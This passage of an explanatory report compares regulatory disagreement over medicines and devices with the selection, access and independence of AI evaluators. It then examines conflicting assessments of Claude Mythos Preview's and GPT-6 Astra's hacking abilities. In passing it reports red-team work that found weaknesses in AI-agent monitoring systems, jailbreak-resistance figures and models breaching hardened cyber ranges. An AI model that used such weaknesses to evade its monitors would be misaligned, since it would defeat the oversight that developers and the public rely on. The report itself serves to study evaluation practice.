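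A single regulator would have given patients on both continents the same answer in 2010, but that answer might have been wrong for all of them. With separate regulators, a mistake affects fewer people, and one agency can change course without persuading the other. But neither has to respond to the other's reasoning. The FDA never had to explain to the EMA why its restrictions would work, and the EMA never had to say how it judged the re-examined trial.

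### Why regulators agree on licences and differ on warnings

Rosiglitazone was an unusual case, judging by licensing decisions. Officials from the EMA and FDA compared their agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new medicines between 2014 and 2016, and the EMA reports that the agencies agreed on more than 90%. The FDA at first turned down eight drugs that the EMA approved, and the EMA turned down one that the FDA approved. After companies resubmitted applications or asked for re-examination, only two disagreements remained, according to RAPS's *EMA and FDA historically agree on just about every...*.

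Warnings about drugs already on sale are a different matter. Researchers in Australia and Canada collected 1,441 safety advisories that four national regulators had issued from 2007 to 2016, covering 680 combinations of a drug and a risk. Brennan (2019), in *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory*, gives the figures:

| Regulator | Risks of drugs approved in its country | Risks it issued an advisory about |
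|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (MHRA) | 657 | 344 (52.4%) |
| Canada (Health Canada) | 635 | 317 (49.9%) |
| United States (FDA) | 647 | 265 (41.0%) |
| Australia (TGA) | 619 | 183 (29.6%) |

One of the researchers explained in *Little Consistency Among Leading Nations Regarding Drug Safety Warnings* that fewer than 10% of cases led to warnings about the risk from every regulator with the drug on its market.

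Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose their cases. The study of warnings included a risk only if at least one regulator had warned about it, so it left out every risk that all four had considered and thought too minor to mention. The licensing study included all the easy cases, in which a company had good evidence and both agencies approved the drug. Agreement on licensing would look much worse if the study had counted only the drugs that at least one agency had refused.

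The rest of the gap is probably real. When a company applies for a licence, both agencies get much the same trials, and both must decide. The company has often asked them in advance what evidence they want, and can do so jointly. When the EMA and FDA diverged, the most common reason was that they disagreed about whether the drug worked. The next most common was that they had different data, often because the EMA received the application later and saw results from longer follow-up.

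Nobody applies for a safety warning, so each regulator has to notice the risk itself, decide whether it is serious enough and choose how to tell doctors. Some have more staff for this than others. Gerald Dal Pan, who ran the FDA's drug safety surveillance, pointed out that regulators announce new risks mainly by changing a drug's official labelling, and that each has its own criteria for issuing an advisory on top of a label change. A country that only changed the label could look as if it had ignored the danger. Dal Pan also said that agencies share information mainly to understand one another's reasons, and that reaching the same outcome is secondary.

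Regulators can also agree to license a drug but differ in their reasoning. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined 28 cancer drugs that the EMA approved after the FDA had approved them by a fast route. For 19 of these drugs, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis.

Even regulators that share an agency differ in which drugs they warn about. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared warnings about drugs with EU-wide licences in France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, then an EU member. For 53 of these drugs, at least one of the four national regulators had publicly warned doctors or reported the drug's withdrawal, but all four had done so for only 17.

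## Choosing a favourable evaluator

If two regulators interpret the same evidence differently, a company has good reason to care which one assesses it. Lawyers call it forum shopping when a claimant picks the court most likely to rule in their favour, and companies can choose evaluators or countries in the same way. This is easier when evaluators depend on the company for fees or access, because a strict evaluator risks losing its next job. It is easiest when the company can drop an unfavourable evaluation without anyone else finding out.

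### Honest evaluators, biased result

Suppose that the invented AI model Larch has a true danger score of 60, and that a rule requires extra safeguards at 55 or above. Every evaluator is honest, but the tests are noisy, so each evaluator's score follows a normal distribution centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 5. A single evaluator then scores Larch below 55 by accident about 16% of the time. If the developer commissions *n* independent evaluations and publishes only the lowest score, the chance that Larch escapes the safeguards is

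1 − 0.841ⁿ.

| Evaluations commissioned | Average published score | Chance of a score below 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 57.2 | 29% |
| 5 | 54.2 | 58% |
| 10 | 52.3 | 82% |

Nothing in the published report would look wrong, because the evaluator who wrote it did the work properly. The bias comes from the developer withholding the other four reports. If the developer had to publish all five scores, their average would be centred on 60 with a standard deviation of only 2.2.

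Full publication doesn't stop a developer from choosing a favourable evaluator if it can predict their results. The developer can hire the evaluator that allows a model the fewest attempts at each task, publish the whole report, and have no unfavourable results to withhold. To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to choose the evaluator or set the method.

### Choosing a country for a medicine

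Drug companies can choose their reference member state. *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), by the sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis, studies the effect of that choice using interviews with regulators and companies. The British and Swedish agencies got almost all their income from company fees, and agencies competed for applications, largely by working faster. Abraham and Lewis worried that this would weaken the protection of patients. But an agency may be fast because it employs more assessors, so the book is better evidence that agencies had a motive to please companies than that they licensed bad drugs.

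In the 377 licensing disputes that Ebbers and colleagues studied, the failure rate varied widely between these countries:

| Reference member state | Disputes | Applications that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 54 | 29 (54%) |
| Germany | 68 | 9 (13%) |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 6 (12%) |
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 (5%) |
| Sweden | 37 | 0 |
| All others | 86 | 22 (26%) |

Denmark handled 14% of the disputes and 41% of the failures. A failure generally means that the reference member state's favourable view of the drug was rejected. This pattern fits forum shopping. Companies may have taken weak applications to Denmark because they expected an easy assessment there, and other countries then objected.

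It also fits a difference in the drugs, since Ebbers and colleagues found that types of medicine were unevenly spread among the countries. But the mix of objections can't be the whole explanation. Objections about study design or equivalence to an existing drug most often led to failure, at a rate of 33%. Even if all 54 Danish disputes had been of these kinds, that rate would have produced about 18 failures instead of 29. Some of the applications may also have been related. Several companies can sell the same generic under different names on the strength of one set of studies, and a single bad study would then cause all their applications to fail. In that case, the 54 disputes would contain much less independent evidence than they seem to.

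The biggest gap is in the applications that nobody disputed. Public data did not show which country had assessed them, so the researchers couldn't work out how often each country's assessments provoked an objection. If a company successfully shopped for a lenient assessor and nobody objected, its application would not appear in the table, which covers only disputes. Sweden's clean record could therefore reflect careful assessments, strong applications or officials who argued well.

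There is better evidence that companies choose their countries with care. Applications that failed involved a median of 5.5 other countries, compared with 8 for those that succeeded, even though more countries should mean more chances of an objection that blocks the application. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that companies foresaw trouble and applied only where they expected less of it. In their survey of companies, applicants had withdrawn 20 of 208 applications from at least one country while continuing elsewhere, and 19 of the 20 still ended in a licence. This shows that a company could leave one country out and still get its licence in others. It doesn't show how many dangerous drugs were licensed, because companies said that most withdrawals had nothing to do with safety.

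### A hip implant that did not exist

Makers of medical devices had far more choice. To be sold in Europe, a hip implant needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private firm that the manufacturer picks and pays, rather than approval from a public authority. In 2012 there were dozens of these bodies, and a certificate from any of them let the manufacturer sell throughout the EU.

That October the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* published a joint investigation, which Deborah Cohen described in *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation*. Reporters posed as a Chinese manufacturer and offered certifiers the file for an invented metal-on-metal hip. The file described faults like those of real implants that manufacturers had recalled for releasing metal into patients' bodies. Some certifiers were still willing to approve the hip, and a representative of one told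 the reporters that the certifier was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

An undercover investigation can't show how common such certifiers were, and no certificate for the fake hip was ever used. But a manufacturer with a bad product needs only one lenient certifier, so the most lenient certifier matters more than the average one.

The European Commission had already proposed reforming EU law a month before the investigation, after a French company, PIP, had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone under a valid certificate. In 2013 the Commission tightened the conditions for becoming a notified body and told certifiers to make unannounced factory visits. The full reform, Regulation 2017/745, has applied since May 2021. Teams that include experts from the Commission and other countries now vet each certifier, and a panel of independent experts reviews the certifier's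 work on certain high-risk implants.

The regulation also addresses shopping directly by barring a manufacturer from applying to two certifiers at once for the same assessment. A manufacturer must also disclose any earlier application that it withdrew before a decision or that another certifier refused. If a manufacturer withdraws, the certifier must tell the other certifiers. These rules make it hard to hide an abandoned evaluation, but manufacturers still choose their certifier and pay its fees.

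### Changing who hires the auditor: Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a more thorough remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes their two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before.

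The new system assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory could not reward a favourable report or punish an unfavourable one. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just under the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution standard. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

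Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported much more truthfully where the fund paid them and kept misreporting where the factory paid them. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model's behaviour. A second team can return to the same chimney with the same instrument and expect a similar reading. Two evaluators of an AI model may use different methods in good faith, and the developer may replace the model before anyone can repeat the test. Independent replication requires lasting access to the same model, even after newer versions have replaced it, as Charnock,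 Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that such access would make it harder for developers to publish only their best runs.

### Who chooses AI evaluators, and who pays

In late 2026 AI developers still largely choose their own evaluators. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had worked with AISI before, and the refusal caused concern inside the British government. The refusal shows that a developer can leave out even a government evaluator with a strong record, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic feared a bad result.

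Payment is less of a problem than it was in Gujarat, at least for the nonprofits. METR relies on donations, along with other income such as a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, so losing any one developer's goodwill wouldn't threaten its finances. Transluce isn't taking payment for its work at OpenAI either. But METR still uses a significant amount of free computing from developers, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

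Access is the scarcer resource. An AI evaluator that reports too much danger might not be given access again, just as a Gujarat auditor who reported too much pollution might not be hired again. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to work there probably cannot avoid operational dependence completely.

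### How much an evaluator can see

A developer can also influence the result through the access it grants. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send it questions and read its answers | Minimal information |
| 2 | Also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words | Substantial information |
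| 3 | See all its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive information, for example on training data and safeguards |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Evaluators also get different amounts of time. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while some other outside evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days. A short test with little access tends to miss dangerous abilities. It can also exaggerate them, because evaluators have no time to rerun a test that went wrong. A developer that wants a reassuring report can therefore improve its chances of getting one, even from a strict evaluator, by allowing only five days for the work.

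Access improved greatly in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic calls this employee-like access. Its other evaluators, such as Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

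OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with its four embedded assessors in November and thinks OpenAI chose the assessors well, but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. METR has more freedom within its assignment. It will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards), but the agreement limits this first phase to that run.

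### Who can redact, delay or block a report

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI kept a general right to block an unfavourable report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Both companies can still remove information before publication, and OpenAI can also ask for a delay.

| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
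|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, and statements by employees that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit the conclusions |

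OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo Research to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo calls the right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. These rights partly remedy selective publication, because readers at least learn that evidence is missing, though not whether it was favourable.

The first big test came within weeks, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, redactions in METR's assessment of four developers earlier that year had generally not affected information important to its conclusions.

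Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator might well interpret it differently, but would need to see it first. The FDA's advisers could argue about rosiglitazone because they had the trial data.

One answer is to let someone trusted see the whole report. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to it. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the organisation that controls the company. Another answer is to keep earlier versions visible. When METR (2026) revised its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published the original alongside the update, with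 an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed after discussions with the company.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it finds something alarming in that model and OpenAI never releases it, the public may hear nothing, even if staff and automated agents keep using the model inside the company. The public record would then be much the same as if OpenAI had abandoned the evaluation.

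### Doubts about the evaluators' own leanings

Some critics think evaluators exaggerate the danger. Several evaluators, including people at METR, have close ties to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. Other critics think evaluators are too friendly with the companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that both complaints were circulating in September 2026, and that some White House officials and AI executives shared the second.

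Some outside evaluators do have ties to AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would have to withdraw from the audit.

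METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to judge its models. That is a fair point about skill, but METR's record better addresses the worry about loyalty. In 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, and METR announced both results. But developers may welcome learning about faults they can fix, so these reports are a weaker test of independence than a finding that a profitable model should stay off the market.

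Goodfire's position is more awkward. It will use its own software to analyse OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

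A system like Gujarat's would deal with some of these problems. A public body could draw an evaluator at random from a list of qualified teams, pay it from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat a sample of its tests on a stored checkpoint. Developers could also have to register every evaluation before it begins, so that an abandoned one leaves a record. But few teams have the skills and security to do the work, and many of them know one another. Random assignment would stop a developer from picking the friendliest team, but it wouldn't correct a bias that most of the teams share.

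Widening the list of evaluators would help with that. Commercial contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would have little reason to be lenient, but it would have a motive to find fault and to learn the other company's secrets. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If another team can repeat a test and get the same result, the first team's ties to the developer matter much less.

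## Claude Mythos Preview: conflicting judgements of its hacking ability

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public because of its skill at hacking. About 50 companies received access through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Over the next two months, other evaluators variously described the model as a major advance, no better than a publicly available rival, and little improvement on older tools.

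### What Anthropic claimed

To break into a system, a hacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software that allows misuse, and an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of that flaw. A burglar who notices a loose window latch has found a vulnerability, but still needs a way to open the window from outside.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. The company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, said that exploits had worried them most because the model could combine several steps into a complete attack. Anthropic expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the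 long run, but feared that attackers might benefit first.

### AISI's two rounds of tests

The UK's AISI tested the model in April and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

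AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system.

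AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It did not claim more because the test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, the one that Anthropic had given to its Glasswing partners, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports:

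| Range | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts per range are too few to establish by themselves that the newer checkpoint was stronger. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes on The Last Ones about 37% of the time, given nine successes in 20 attempts. For Cooling Tower, the figure is about 21%. Both gaps favour the newer checkpoint, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. The average number of steps completed is more informative than these counts because it also includes progress in failed attempts.

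In the first round, the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were even closer. According to the news site gentic.news, AISI found that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and solved 71.4% of the expert challenges, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The 68.6% is lower than the 73% AISI first published, possibly because AISI had changed the set of challenges. A reader of these figures could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had withheld a model no more capable than one its rival was selling.

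### What the sceptics said

Daniel Stenberg is the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he called Anthropic's announcement a successful marketing stunt. Mythos Preview had examined curl's code, found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the tools the project already used.

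This is good evidence that Mythos Preview added little for curl, but curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Nobody knows how many flaws were left. If there was only one, even a better model could not have found more than Mythos Preview did. Stenberg and Anthropic disagreed partly because Stenberg had results only for curl, while Anthropic had results for many programs and had not yet made most of them public because the programs' makers were still fixing the flaws.

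Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight detected the flaw that Anthropic had presented most prominently, including one model that cost only $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On the subtler 27-year-old flaw, the models' answers ranged from a full explanation to a confident statement that the code was safe.

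Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test that a reader had suggested, in which AISLE showed the models the same code with the flaw fixed. Only one model recognised in every run that the fixed code was safe. In 13 of 19 runs, the models reported a flaw that no longer existed.

False alarms matter much more in a whole program than in a single piece of code. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, of which ten are flawed. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the safe pieces produces about 100 false alarms, so about ten of every eleven reports are false. AISLE's small models had false alarm rates far above 1% on the fixed code, although fixed code is an especially hard case because it closely resembles a known flaw.

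Fort acknowledged most of this. The models received the right code and sometimes a hint, so their results were an upper limit on what they could do alone. Fort also accepted that Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable, and objected only that Anthropic had exaggerated how unique its abilities were. Fort argued that the surrounding system, which chooses where to look and filters out false alarms, matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it has also found real flaws in widely used software with other companies' models. AISLE and Anthropic disagreed mainly because they used different methods. Anthropic had its model search entire programs, while AISLE tested what models could find in code that had already been selected for them.

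XBOW, a firm that tests companies' security by attacking their systems, called Mythos Preview a major advance that missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. But Anthropic had said the model could cost five times as much as an Opus model, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often as good or better for less money. Here too the result depended on the method, as Mythos Preview came out ahead when XBOW allowed each model the same number of tokens, but often did not when it allowed each the same number of dollars.

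### How Epoch AI reconciled the results

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which explains much of the conflict without finding that anyone had made a serious error.

Some of the conflict came from differences between versions. Several early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The checkpoint that Glasswing partners received was much stronger. Both had the same name, so a sceptic who had read accurate results for one appeared to contradict Anthropic's claims about the other.

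Other comparisons used tests that were too easy. A test is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The maximum can be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether models can exploit 898 known flaws, but estimates that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack it requires. A model that scores 60% may therefore have done nearly everything possible. Epoch set the maximum at 65% and found that any maximum from 50% upwards gave much the same result.

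Epoch then placed about fifteen tests on one scale, by adapting the index it uses for AI abilities in general. That index gives each model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests have some models in common. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's two scores make it possible to compare A with C.

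The same formula shows why a saturated test hides a real difference. Suppose that two invented models have abilities of 3 and 5, and that both tests have a steepness of 1:

| | Easy test (*D* = 0) | Hard test (*D* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (*C* = 3) | 95% | 27% |
| Stronger model (*C* = 5) | 99% | 73% |

The gap in ability is the same in both columns, but an evaluator who ran only the easy test would report that the models were about equal, while one who ran only the hard test would report a large improvement. Both would have measured correctly, and they would disagree because they used different tests.

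Epoch expressed the result in months by comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. If the trend rises by *s* points a month and a model scores *g* points above it, the model is *g*/*s* months ahead. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

Epoch considered this clear evidence of a large jump in the ability to exploit flaws. The evidence for a jump above the trend is strong, since even the low end of the interval is three months. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain in size because the two models' intervals overlap. That overlap doesn't mean the models are equal, and the newest and hardest tests showed big gaps between them.

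Weaknesses in the tests also affect the index. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of results, one of them from a test that Anthropic had built and run. Epoch had to read some scores off published charts, and it could not confirm the details of XBOW's test. The number of tries allowed per task also varied between tests, from one to sixteen. This does limited damage because extra tries make a test easier for every model, and the fit can account for that by giving the test a lower difficulty. A developer would distort the comparison if it gave its own model a better setup than rival models had.

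Finally, people had added to the confusion by treating finding flaws and exploiting them as one ability. Nearly all of Epoch's tests measured exploitation, while Stenberg and AISLE were writing mainly about finding flaws. Mythos Preview could be far ahead at exploiting flaws but only slightly ahead at finding them, in which case Anthropic's main worry and Stenberg's disappointment would both be justified.

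### What stayed unresolved

Epoch found no unsaturated test of how well models find flaws in source code, so it looked at how many flaws organisations reported. Among 21 well-known organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. Glasswing partners also praised the model. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, compared it to an elite security researcher. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that such models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But the partners had free use of the model, and Epoch warned that they were not neutral.

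The trouble is that spending on the search rose at the same time as the new model arrived. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. An invented example shows why the totals can't settle the question. Take the 2025 average as 100 and suppose that the two causes multiply:

| | 2025 spending | Higher spending |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 250 |
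| Mythos Preview | 145 | 362 |

In this case, higher spending multiplied the number of flaws by 2.5, and the new model multiplied it by only 1.45. If the 250 and the 145 were swapped, the model would have been the main cause of the increase. The public record contains only the 100 and the 362, which are the same either way. Neither side could win this part of the dispute by reading that record more carefully, because the evidence needed did not exist.

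A test that fills in all four boxes would separate the causes. Researchers would give an older model and Mythos Preview separate copies of the same programs, with the same surrounding software and the same budget in dollars, and then repeat the search with a much larger budget. AI tools should not have already searched these programs, as they had with curl. The programs should also contain some unpublished flaws that the researchers already know about, so they can measure how many each model misses. The experts who check the reports should not know which model wrote them, and should count false alarms as well as real flaws.

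Mythos Preview may have helped most with false alarms. It seems to have produced fewer of them than earlier models, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it. It was also better at judging how serious a flaw was. Both improvements save defenders time, even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors. They also suggest that finding and exploiting flaws are not entirely separate skills, since a model that improves at one also improves at part of the other.

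### Whether the restriction was justified

No such test could settle whether Anthropic should have withheld the model, because that depends partly on the threshold for calling a model dangerous. Fort compared Mythos Preview with what cheap models could already do, a standard by which a model is a special danger only if it adds something new. AISI asked what the model could do to a vulnerable network. By that standard, an ability can be dangerous even if several models have it.

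Whether to restrict the model also depends on which mistake is worse. A needless restriction leaves most defenders without a useful tool, and Fort worried that one company would control access to an important defence. But if the model is released too soon, attackers can use it before defenders have fixed their software. Epoch concluded that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Someone who doubts they can has good reason to favour the restriction, even if Mythos Preview was only a few months ahead of its rivals.

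### How later models changed the question

The restriction bought less than a year. OpenAI soon had a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and made it available to ordinary subscribers.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, one level lower. It first said that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra. By September 2 it said that Astra had reached that level (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*).

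AISI had by then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. Its designers deliberately left no way in, whereas earlier ranges had contained a weak route for models to discover. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models broke in every time they completed a run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

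| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Stenberg had suspected that a developer's warnings about its own model were a form of advertising. In this case AISI, a government evaluator, ran its own test and said that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

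The test still had important limits, listed in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. One standard protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. This may have made the range easier than a well-protected network should be, though not easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed under these conditions.

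This matters because another evaluator had reached a different conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a model that could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", or allowed the model different amounts of time and money. The disagreement looks like another difference in method, though they may also have tested different versions. AISI could reduce the disagreement by correcting the error and testing the same checkpoint again.

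Tests also soon became saturated again. AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but two models got the maximum score on its first use, so they can now be ranked on it only by time and cost. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, one of the tests that had helped Epoch to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. The score fell to 39% on a version that used only flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones during training.

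By December, evaluators no longer seriously doubted the models' hacking abilities, and the main question was whether safeguards could control them. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test that tries to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59% of the time. But real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. AISI's tests with the safeguards off don't measure this either.

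Real attacks don't yet show how much the strongest models help attackers. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. All of them used known kinds of weakness, and the agency largely blamed easily available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

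## Anthropic and METR: was a danger threshold crossed?

The disputes over Claude Mythos Preview were mostly about what one model could do. In 2026, Anthropic and METR both thought that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they disagreed over whether Anthropic had shown this, and later over whether its models had crossed a threshold in the company's own rules.

### The risk reports and the threshold for automated research

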